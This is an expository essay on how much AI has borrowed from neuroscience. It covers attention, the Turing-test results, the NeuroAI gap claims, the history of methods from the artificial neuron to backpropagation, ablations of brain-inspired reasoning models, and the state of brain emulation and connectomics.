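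*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, a January 2025 essay in The Transmitter, explains how far a transformer is from a neural circuit. The brain is full of loops, in which a neuron's output eventually affects its own later input. A decade ago, engineers working on speech and language mostly used recurrent neural networks, which also have loops. These networks process one word at a time and update an internal state after each. They were hard to train because the error signal had to travel back through every step. If each step shrinks the signal by 10 percent, only about 0.003 percent is left after a hundred words. A transformer has no such loops, and its attention step links a pronoun such as "it" directly to the noun it refers to, such as "vase," however many words come between them.

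The brain also keeps track of time through its own changing activity, whereas a position tag records only the order of the words. According to the essay, ChatGPT couldn't follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without calling a separate program. The essay adds that transformers have no working memory and use the growing text instead. That's a little too strong, since programs that run transformers normally store and reuse the keys and values of earlier words.

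The arithmetic of attention is the oddest part to a biologist. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies incoming activity by weights that stay fixed after training. Attention instead multiplies two sets of activity, the query and the key, which both change with every sentence. The essay calls this "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons."

Some neuroscientists see a closer likeness. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) compares attention to the way surrounding context changes how cells in the cortex respond to what a person sees. Both processes give some inputs more influence than others, but this is a resemblance in purpose, and it would hold for almost any system that has to pick out what matters.

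The transformer is still partly based on the brain, because it stores what it has learned in the strengths of connections between simple units. However, it doesn't contain a model of any brain region. Some newer designs bring back a running internal state, partly to save energy, but according to the essay, they also rely on operations that are easy for a digital computer and hard for neurons.

### How AI and neuroscience parted

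Computer science separated from neuroscience in a similar way much earlier. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a 49-page report that set out the design of the modern digital computer, and the only work it cited was a paper on networks of idealized neurons. Computer designers soon stopped looking to the brain for ideas. The Transmitter's essay predicts that AI researchers will do the same, and says AI may now have more to offer neuroscience than the other way around.

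David Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an October interview in The Transmitter, he traces the "divergent paths" of neuroscience and AI from their shared beginnings and considers where they could still meet. The interview's introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term.

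The split may also have been partly an accident of hardware. The notes to *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, a March 2026 podcast interview with Sussillo, raise the question of whether AI is locked into transformers and graphics chips, and suggest that studying the brain might be the only way out. Such a lock-in could happen because graphics chips are good at doing many identical calculations at once. In training, a transformer can process every word of a text at the same time, while a recurrent network has to process the words one at a time. Transformers therefore did well on the available chips, companies bought more of those chips, and any design that needed different hardware fell further behind.

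If that is right, the success of transformers doesn't show that they are the best possible design. But strong AI only needs a design that is good enough, and the lock-in means that transformers get most of the money and effort.

Neuroscience and AI show signs of renewed contact. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports on a citation analysis that found the connection is real and "gaining momentum." However, citations are a better measure of what researchers read than of what makes their systems work.

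### Conversation without the principles

We can now check Kurzweil's 2005 claim that no simple tricks, "short of fully mastering the principles of human intelligence," would let a computer converse convincingly, even in text messages.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported the best-known test of this. As UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes, each interrogator had a split screen and chatted with a person and an AI at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them undergraduates and others paid volunteers recruited online. The researchers gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, which told them to play a particular kind of person with a particular way of writing. The table gives the share of conversations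 in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human:

| System | With persona prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA (a 1960s program that follows simple rules) | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

If the interrogators had been guessing, every figure would be close to 50 percent. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four, and they couldn't reliably tell LLaMa from the real person. This version of the test is harder for a machine than one in which the interrogator talks to a single partner, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. The researchers also ran a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, and according to the university, models passed as human there too.

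The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, so one could object that it was a trick. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing how much they knew. He thinks they can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so. Still, the prompt only told the models what sort of person to be, and the same instructions could not make ELIZA hold a flexible conversation.

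ELIZA's score is a better reason for caution, because if a program that understands nothing can win 23 percent of the time, many interrogators must have been judging by weak clues. Under the much stricter rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, three judges interview each candidate for two hours. So the experiment doesn't settle that bet, and it gives very little evidence about whether the models could do a scientist's job.

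Kurzweil's claim that strong AI requires the principles of human intelligence can be read in two ways. One reading is that people must master those principles before they can build such a machine. This is false, because companies built models like ChatGPT without a working theory of the cortex. They don't fully understand the models either. The Transmitter's essay notes that knowing every connection in ChatGPT hasn't led to a deep understanding of how it works. The other reading is that the machine must embody those principles, whether or not anyone knows what they are. This could still be true, since training on human text may have led the models to some of the same methods the brain uses. But in that case engineers can get the principles without studying the brain, so strong AI still would not depend on reverse-engineering it.

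### Birds and airplanes

People on both sides compare AI to flight. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil points out that engineers built all of aviation on one subtle effect, the difference in air pressure that helps to lift a wing. He expects AI engineers to do the same with the brain's principles. On the other side, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that people succeeded at flying once they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics.

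The history of flight offers some support to both sides. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to recover their balance, and the brothers built a wing that twisted. But they also gave up flapping, used an engine and propellers, and tested up to two hundred small wings in a wind tunnel. Orville Wright later compared learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, since you only notice how it is done once you know the trick. Similar hindsight could explain why people see resemblances to the brain in transformers after the fact.

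The wind tunnel is the part of the Wrights' work most relevant to AI. The Wrights could measure one wing's lift and then try another, so they didn't need to know why a bird's wing had its shape. AI developers can likewise change a model's design, train it, and measure how well it predicts text or completes a task. They can therefore make progress without a theory of intelligence, as long as the measurements track what people want. The comparison with flight can't establish that they do, because predicting text is only a stand-in for intelligence, whereas lift is most of what a wing is for.

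Aircraft engineers copied the part of flight they needed and left out much of what birds are good at, such as landing on a branch or living on seeds. Many neuroscientists think AI engineers have done the same.

### The reply from NeuroAI

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and program managers to discuss NeuroAI. The workshop led to a report by Fellous and colleagues and a shorter paper by Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, whose October draft argues that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps in current AI.

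The first is the physical world. AI can pass the bar exam, they write, but it can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. No existing system can go into an unfamiliar kitchen, separate an egg and make an omelet. In 2005, Kurzweil thought machines would probably be able to clean a house within ten years, and he expected language to come last. Zador and colleagues say the most capable robot in most homes is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture.

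They think animals do better partly because their brains and bodies evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimeter, and springy tendons do mechanically what a stiff robot's computer has to calculate. Animals also learn by acting. A child has spent months picking things up before hearing the word "heavy," while a language model learns the word from text. The gap is real but varies by task, and the same paper acknowledges that robots have learned to walk over natural terrain and that AI controllers have raced drones at champion level.

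The second gap is that most AI systems stop learning when their training ends. A program that reads medical scans, for example, may do worse at a new hospital with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. The brain seems to avoid this by using two systems. The hippocampus stores single events quickly and replays them during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb the general patterns slowly without overwriting older memories.

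In late 2026 this gap is narrower for language than for anything else. Zador and colleagues call the leading language models "impressively robust" within their domain. Models can also search documents and take in millions of tokens at once, which Zador and colleagues consider workarounds. They go too far in claiming that a model has no internal signal when it makes something up. Researchers at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly. But a model's weights still don't usually change as it works, so what it learns on one job is lost unless somebody saves it.

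The third gap is efficiency. The paper puts the electricity needed to train a leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Over twenty years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, so one training run takes as much energy as 14,000 brains use from birth to age twenty. The gap in data is larger. A child would need about 1.8 million years to hear the 15 trillion words that a large model may train on.

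These comparisons are a little unfair. Each person has to learn from scratch, but a company can train a model once and copy it. If a hundred million people use the model, training it takes 500 watt-hours per user, about what a brain uses in a day. Running the model also takes energy, and companies keep training new ones. The data comparison also leaves out that a trained model can often pick up a new word or task from a few examples. Still, nobody has closed either gap, and companies have tended to use their efficiency gains to build larger models.

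### Do the gaps block strong AI or make it expensive?

The energy gap is mostly a matter of expense, and the expense is smaller than it sounds. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity costs $4 million, a small part of the hundreds of millions of dollars that the paper gives as the total cost of training. A robot can't carry a data center around, and high costs do limit who can build such systems, but those costs won't stop a company that can afford them.

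Data is more of a problem, because money can't always buy it. The world has an enormous amount of text, but far fewer recordings of someone repairing an old boiler by touch. An AI that needs a million examples will struggle where only a hundred exist. Simulation can sometimes supply the rest, and many walking robots learn this way.

Whether the physical gap blocks strong AI depends on what counts as strong AI. An AI that can't make an omelet doesn't match people in every area, but it might still pass Byrnes's test of building a billion-dollar company, since it could hire people to do the physical work. Fellous and colleagues suggest that a body is necessary for general intelligence, because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. That is weak evidence, since every agreed example is also made of living cells. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general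 intelligence, but they don't offer a test to distinguish this from the real thing.

The learning gap is the most likely to be a real obstacle. Running a company for years means building on thousands of small lessons. An AI that can hold a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words or about eighty hours of speech, will eventually have to rely on notes. Keeping notes doesn't make people with severe amnesia good managers. But an AI can write and search its notes far faster than a person can, and its developers can train the next version on what the last one did. AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics despite this gap, though a proof requires less knowledge of a particular workplace than most jobs do.

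Even a true obstacle would show that strong AI needs the brain only if the brain were the only place to find the solution, or at least the quickest. The workshop's evidence for this is thin, and its participants listed "Not enough 'success stories'" among the weaknesses of their field. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 27 authors, including Zador, Richards, Sussillo, Marblestone and Hawkins, had already called for investment in NeuroAI to speed up progress. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the money went into making transformers larger.

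The 2026 paper says that scaling "may well continue to produce gains" and that people will need brain-inspired alternatives whether the current approach levels off in three years or in fifteen. The difference is crucial for Kurzweil's forecast. The brain may well supply the next idea if transformers level off in three years, but engineers could reach strong AI before they need ideas from the brain if transformers keep improving for fifteen.

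## What AI has actually taken from neuroscience

In 2022, 27 researchers calling for investment in NeuroAI wrote that neuroscience "should continue to drive AI progress." According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, their paper set off a public argument about how much AI had taken from neuroscience and how much it should take in future. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the usual history, in which the brain's architecture inspired machine learning from the 1950s on. Gershman (2024) reviewed such claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction."

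For each method, we can ask whether a finding about the brain came first, whether the engineers used that finding, and whether the method would have appeared anyway. We can't rerun history to answer the last question, but the answer is probably yes if people who weren't thinking about brains came up with nearly the same method at about the same time.

| Method | Brain finding first? | Did engineers use it? | Would it have appeared anyway? |
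|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Probably, but later |
| Temporal-difference learning | Only findings about behavior | Yes | Probably |
| Experience replay | No | As encouragement | Yes |
| Backpropagation | No | No | Yes |

### The artificial neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the self-taught logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons. They took three facts from physiology: a neuron either fires or doesn't, it fires when enough inputs arrive together, and some inputs can stop it from firing. Their artificial neuron counts its active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With two inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is 2 and "A or B" if the threshold is 1. An inhibitory input supplies "not," and networks of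 these units can compute any formula of basic logic.

These units couldn't learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection gets stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps another to fire, and in the late 1950s another psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, built adjustable connections into the perceptron, the ancestor of today's networks. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a history of the field, calls this idea of changeable synapses central to modern networks. Hebb's idea was still a hypothesis when Rosenblatt borrowed it. Physiologists didn't publish a clear demonstration of lasting strengthening until 1973.

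Other fields had most of the pieces too. McCulloch and Pitts drew on Turing's work on computation, as *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* points out. Claude Shannon had shown in 1937 that electrical switches could carry out the same logic. In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher had told species of iris apart by adding up weighted measurements of each flower and comparing the total with a cutoff, which is nearly what a perceptron does.

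Somebody would probably have invented the single unit without any physiology. It's much less obvious that anyone would have spent decades connecting thousands of units without the brain as evidence that this could work.

The model has been far more useful in engineering than in biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems.

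### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are the best example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of edge-detecting cells in cats around 1960, and Kunihiko Fukushima openly based his neocognitron on them in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used a similar layout in a network that read handwritten zip codes, and trained the whole network with backpropagation.

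A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image, so a filter that detects vertical edges in the top left corner detects them everywhere. LeCun's network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because many connections shared the same weight. With fewer weights to set, it could learn from about 7,300 examples.

The brain doesn't seem to reuse the same edge detector across the visual field. A neuron in one patch of cortex has no known way of copying its synapse strengths to a neuron in another, so each patch has to develop its own edge detectors. Engineers took the layout from the cat's visual cortex and improved on it by copying connection strengths, which is easy only for a computer.

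The method became famous in 2012, half a century after the underlying finding about cats. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to name the main object in a photograph. Each program got five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up missed 26.2 percent. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs on two gaming graphics cards.

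AlexNet also borrowed a newer idea, having highly active units damp their neighbors. Krizhevsky and his colleagues compared this step to lateral inhibition in real neurons and reported that it cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tested a deeper network with and without the step and found that it used more memory and time without helping. Designers soon dropped it.

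Convolutional networks would probably have appeared even without Hubel and Wiesel's research on cat vision. Engineers had been sliding filters along signals for decades. In the late 1980s Alex Waibel and his colleagues built a speech recognition network that reused the same weights at every moment, because a speech sound is the same whenever it occurs, and that reasoning requires no neuroscience. But Fukushima had already built a convolutional network based on Hubel and Wiesel's findings, so their work probably saved AI several years.

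### Prediction errors and dopamine

A program learning backgammon gets the result only at the end of the game, so it is hard to tell which of its moves were good. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by comparing each prediction with the next one. If the program estimates a 60 percent chance of winning, and one turn later estimates 70 percent, then the earlier estimate was probably too low. The program can correct that estimate without waiting for the result.

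The correction depends on the same prediction error that Byrnes's critic uses, with a discount added:

*δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

Here δ is the error, *r* is the reward and *V* is the value predicted for a situation. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Accounts differ on where reinforcement learning came from. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits neuroscience and psychology, while *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* traces it to control theory and a mathematical planning method called dynamic programming. Psychology did contribute. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only to the extent that something surprises them, and Sutton, who had studied psychology, set out to extend that idea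 to predictions over time. But Arthur Samuel at IBM had already written a checkers program, described in 1959, that adjusted its score for a position to match its score a few moves later. The psychologists had also studied animals' behavior rather than the activity of their neurons.

Sutton published the general method in 1988. In the following years, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded a puzzling pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. At first the neurons fired when the monkey got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, their activity dropped exactly when the juice was due.

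A small calculation reproduces all of this. Suppose there are three steps: a light comes on, there is a pause, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Every prediction starts at 0, γ is 1, and after each step the animal corrects the earlier prediction by half the error. The light comes at random times, so nothing predicts it.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pause | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
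| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained animal, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the second trial, for example, the animal expects 0.5 during the pause, because it corrected half of the first trial's error. The juice is therefore a smaller surprise (1 − 0.5), and the pause is better than the animal expected when it saw the light (0.5 − 0). Over many trials the error moves back to the light, as the monkeys' dopamine activity did. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal this prediction error, and their theory is still one of the most successful in neuroscience.

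A later AI method also explained brain recordings. In 2017, DeepMind researchers found that game-playing programs learned better when they predicted the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported that dopamine neurons in mice vary in the way this method would require, with some reacting as though they expected large rewards and others small ones.

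In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray quotes Gershman's explanation for why this keeps happening. Gershman thinks the structure of a problem constrains an algorithm more than anything else does, and that solutions designed by engineers often turn out to be good models of the brain. Murray's example is the Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements. An electrical engineer invented it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists adopted it later. If Gershman is right, we can infer little about where an AI method came from by finding it in the brain.

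### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind reported on a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. One moment of a game looks almost exactly like the next, so a network that trains on its latest experience keeps learning from nearly identical examples and loses what it learned earlier. DeepMind's program instead stored its last million steps and trained on random batches of 32, a method called replay. In *Breakout*, the program scored about 317 points with replay and 10 without it.

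The hippocampus does something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells active together while a rat explored were active together again while it slept. DeepMind's paper described its replay as biologically inspired. According to MIT's Picower Institute, where Wilson works, DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick credited Wilson's research with directly influencing learning algorithms.

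But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had published the method in 1992, under the name "experience replay," as a way for a robot to learn more from each trial. DeepMind cited Lin as well. The biology may have influenced DeepMind's researchers by making them take an old technique more seriously, but it wasn't the source of the technique. The two kinds of replay also differ, since rats replay places in sequence, sometimes backwards, while DeepMind shuffled individual steps because their order was causing the trouble.

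A later version replayed surprising experiences more often and beat random replay in 41 of the 49 games. Its designers pointed to evidence that rats also replay rewarding or surprising experiences more often. They also cited a 1993 planning algorithm that already put its most surprising updates first.

### Backpropagation

Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network has one input, one middle unit and one output, connected by two weights:

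- The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit's value is 0.5.
- The second weight is 0.4, so the output is 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the output should go up.
- Raising the second weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05, because the middle unit's value is 0.5.
- Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the middle unit by 0.1, and so raises the output by 0.04, because the second weight is 0.4.

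The effect of the first weight depends on the second, which comes after it, so backpropagation starts at the output and works backward. It multiplies these effects as it goes and covers millions of weights in a single pass.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, applies the chain rule from calculus. Control engineers used a version of it around 1960 to plan flight paths, and the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in computer programs. Paul Werbos proposed using it on neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist, but no finding about neurons had suggested the method.

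If anything, the biology counted against backpropagation. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that real neurons couldn't work this way. Adjusting a synapse would require information about the strengths of other synapses further along, and a nerve fiber normally carries its pulses in one direction. Engineers who insisted on biological realism would have missed the most important training method in the field. Neuroscientists have since looked for ways the brain could approximate backpropagation, so here too they got a question to work on from AI.

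### Testing a brain-inspired design

It's hard to tell from history alone how much an idea borrowed from neuroscience contributed to AI. A better test is an ablation, which means removing the idea from a working system and seeing what happens. A recent design made this possible.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small network with two parts that run at different speeds. The fast part does several rounds of detailed calculation, then the slow part updates once and sets a new direction, and the cycle repeats. The paper justifies this design on the grounds that the brain relies heavily on similar hierarchies, in which some regions change more slowly than others. The network had only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of colored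 grids and applies it to a new grid. Several far larger language models of the time scored lower.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, analyzed the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32 percent on puzzles its developers had never seen, still impressive for its size. But when the team replaced the two-speed core with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original, even without tuning.

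Most of the performance came from an outer loop, hardly discussed in the original paper, that feeds the model's answer back in for correction. One round of correction added 13 points, and going from one round to eight roughly doubled the score. The team also found that the model scored 31 percent when trained only on the examples that came with the test puzzles, compared with 41 percent when trained on other puzzles as well. So the model was learning each puzzle's own rule more than it was learning to reason.

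The Tiny Recursive Model dropped the hierarchy completely. *Less is More* (2025) describes this follow-up, in which one two-layer network improves its answer again and again, with no appeal to biology:

| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
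| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set) | 5% | 8% |

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs on grid puzzles over 16 steps. The hierarchical model steadily corrected its mistakes, but so did two transformers that ran in a loop. A plain transformer and an older kind of network made no progress and still had more than 30 wrong squares at the end.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how well the hierarchical model's Sudoku skill carries over to a different grid size. After training on ordinary nine-by-nine puzzles, the model solved 64 percent of new puzzles of that size. It solved none of the four-by-four puzzles, which are trivial for human players, and got only 29 percent of their squares right, when guessing would get about 25 percent. The paper's own design uses just 2 million weights and builds in the fact that the symbols are interchangeable,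 since swapping every 3 with every 7 leaves a Sudoku valid. Gershman would expect this kind of fact to be useful, because it is about the puzzle and not the brain.

Mathematicians were improving rough answers by feeding them back into the same procedure long before anyone knew about neurons, so the loop need not have come from neuroscience, even though the brain is full of loops. These tests covered only one design on puzzles, so they can't show that hierarchy never helps. They do show that a brain-inspired system can succeed for reasons other than its brain-inspired design. Nobody could have known this about the hierarchical model until someone ran the ablation.

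### What researchers cite

Case histories overrepresent famous methods, because those are the ones people remember and argue about. Counting citations avoids this problem. Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, published a citation analysis in The Transmitter in October 2026. The connection between the fields is growing, but Duarte calls it "narrow and tool-heavy." Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, and most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles."

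Earlier counts fit this picture. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that AI was relying less and less on psychology and cognitive science. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) looked at the other direction, examining 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and excluding any with fewer than ten citations. AI terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of 26,374 of them, about 3 percent. The AI methods also tended to stay in the subfield that had developed them, so AI's spread into neuroscience was narrow too, at least until 2020.

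AI could offer neuroscience ideas as well as tools. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) argues that neuroscientists should check whether the brain uses principles that machine learning researchers have discovered, and suggests starting with attention and the laws that describe how networks improve as they grow.

The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. *Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI* proposes tracing the history through the people who carried ideas between the fields. Many people did, including Hinton and Sutton, who both studied psychology, and Demis Hassabis, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the hippocampus before co-founding DeepMind. Citations also miss ideas that have become too familiar to cite; hardly anyone who uses a convolutional network today cites Hubel and Wiesel. This is a fair criticism of citation analysis,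 but we can't tell from a person's training which of their ideas came from it. Hinton, for example, helped popularize backpropagation, which didn't come from the brain.

In the other commentary, Kim Stachenfeld argues that neuroscience has a substantial footprint in AI because the absolute number of neuro-inspired papers is rising. That number can rise while their share of all AI papers falls. With invented figures, if 100 of 1,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience one year and 500 of 50,000 do so later, the number grows fivefold while the share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The number matters more for Kurzweil's purposes, since engineers need useful ideas, whatever share of the literature they make up. But a paper doesn't necessarily produce a useful technique, and AlexNet's lateral inhibition would count as one of these borrowings.

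Stachenfeld also observes in the commentary that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. As the dopamine story shows, engineers can reach the brain's solution by themselves, so we should be careful about treating these parallels as evidence that AI borrowed from neuroscience.

### How steady has the supply been?

Kurzweil expected each good model of a brain region to give engineers another technique. He counted a couple of dozen regions that researchers had modeled by 2005, so we might expect those models to have produced at least a handful of important techniques by now.

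The one clear success came from Lloyd Watts's company, Audience, which turned its model of human hearing into chips that removed background noise from phone calls. Apple put one in the iPhone 4 in 2010. This was the path Kurzweil described, from a brain region to a model to a product. But Apple stopped using the technology two years later, and the leading methods for cleaning up speech are now neural networks that learn the task from recordings.

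The borrowings that lasted, such as the artificial neuron and the layout of convolutional networks, are general ideas that engineers took from fairly simple findings, long before anyone had a detailed model of a brain region. They also took a long time to become useful. Fukushima published his network 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel's main paper on the cat's cortex, and AlexNet came 32 years after that. On that schedule, even a major discovery about the brain in 2005 might not have mattered to AI by 2029.

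In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that AI researchers can mainly get "directional inspirations" from neuroscience, or hints about what to try, and that they usually need mathematics and engineering to work out how. That describes most of these cases well. One hint, that networks of simple units could learn, may have been worth more than everything else neuroscience has given AI. But Kurzweil was counting on a regular supply of working parts, and neuroscience has so far provided very few.

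He could still be right about the future. Perhaps engineers have taken few techniques from neuroscience because neuroscientists understand few brain regions, and they will take more as models of the brain improve. So far, most new techniques have come from the other sources in his toolkit.

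## How far the reverse-engineering of the brain has come

In 2005 Kurzweil forecast detailed models of every brain region by the late 2020s, along with billions of tiny recording robots in the brain's capillaries. As of late 2026, neither is close to coming true.

The Stentrode is probably the nearest thing to his robots. It is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that surgeons thread through a vein in the neck until it lies next to the part of the brain that controls movement. Some paralyzed people have used one to operate a computer. But a patient gets one device rather than billions, it sits in a vein roughly a thousand times as wide as a capillary, and it picks up the blended activity of many neurons.

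*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that scanners outside the head still can't distinguish single neurons, so researchers usually have to open the skull to do that. Schons describes the two main methods in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Implanted electrodes can record about a thousand neurons at a time. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film up to a million of them through a microscope.

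Kurzweil estimates that the resolution of noninvasive scanners doubles every year, or grows about a thousandfold per decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, puts the growth in researchers' ability to collect brain data at roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The best microscopes now measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, for a total of about 20 million measurements a second. Measuring all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. At fivefold growth per decade, reaching that rate would take about 85 years.

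### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Some researchers tried to build brain models without waiting for better data. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, aiming to simulate a rodent's brain in biological detail. In 2009 he told a TED audience that if the project succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to speak to them in ten years. By 2015 his team had simulated about a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A whole rat brain has more than 6,000 times as many neurons.

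The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a ten-year plan to simulate the human brain and a budget of about €1 billion. According to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter against it in 2014. Its leader, Henry Markram, lost control of the project in 2015, and it shifted partly toward building databases and software for other researchers. The project had spent around €600 million by the time it ended in 2023, and it had not produced a working simulation of a human brain.

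Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, blames overpromising and poor management, but also the decision to rely on computation without measuring the cell-level details the simulations needed. Reviewers of one of the collaboration's recent papers called its results solid but thought the team could probably have gotten them with a much smaller part of the model.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But they had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, and they gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times as long as the activity would take in a real brain.

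These projects are evidence against simulating the brain first and measuring it later, but they don't show that the brain is too complicated to model. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle is now a lack of data, and Schons estimates that a very simple simulation of a whole mouse brain would need only about 20 graphics chips.

### From a worm to a cubic millimeter of mouse

Researchers have made much more progress on connectomes. They make one in five steps:

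1. They preserve a dead animal's brain and stain it with heavy metals.
2. They cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick.
3. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
4. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
5. People proofread the result, joining pieces of one neuron that the software has split and separating neurons that it has merged.

The table shows the main steps so far, with the human brain for comparison:

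| | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 | |
| Adult fruit fly's brain | 2024 | 139,000 | about 50 million | 7,000 times as many |
| Cubic millimeter of mouse cortex | 2025 | fewer than 200,000 | 523 million | 10 times as many |
| Human brain | not mapped | 86 billion | about 100 trillion | 190,000 times as many |

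The worm's map took 16 years to make, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, and researchers finished mapping an adult fly's brain, which has about 460 times as many neurons, 38 years later. In September 2026 a team from the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and several partners added a map of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). The neurons it adds to the earlier fly map are mostly in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

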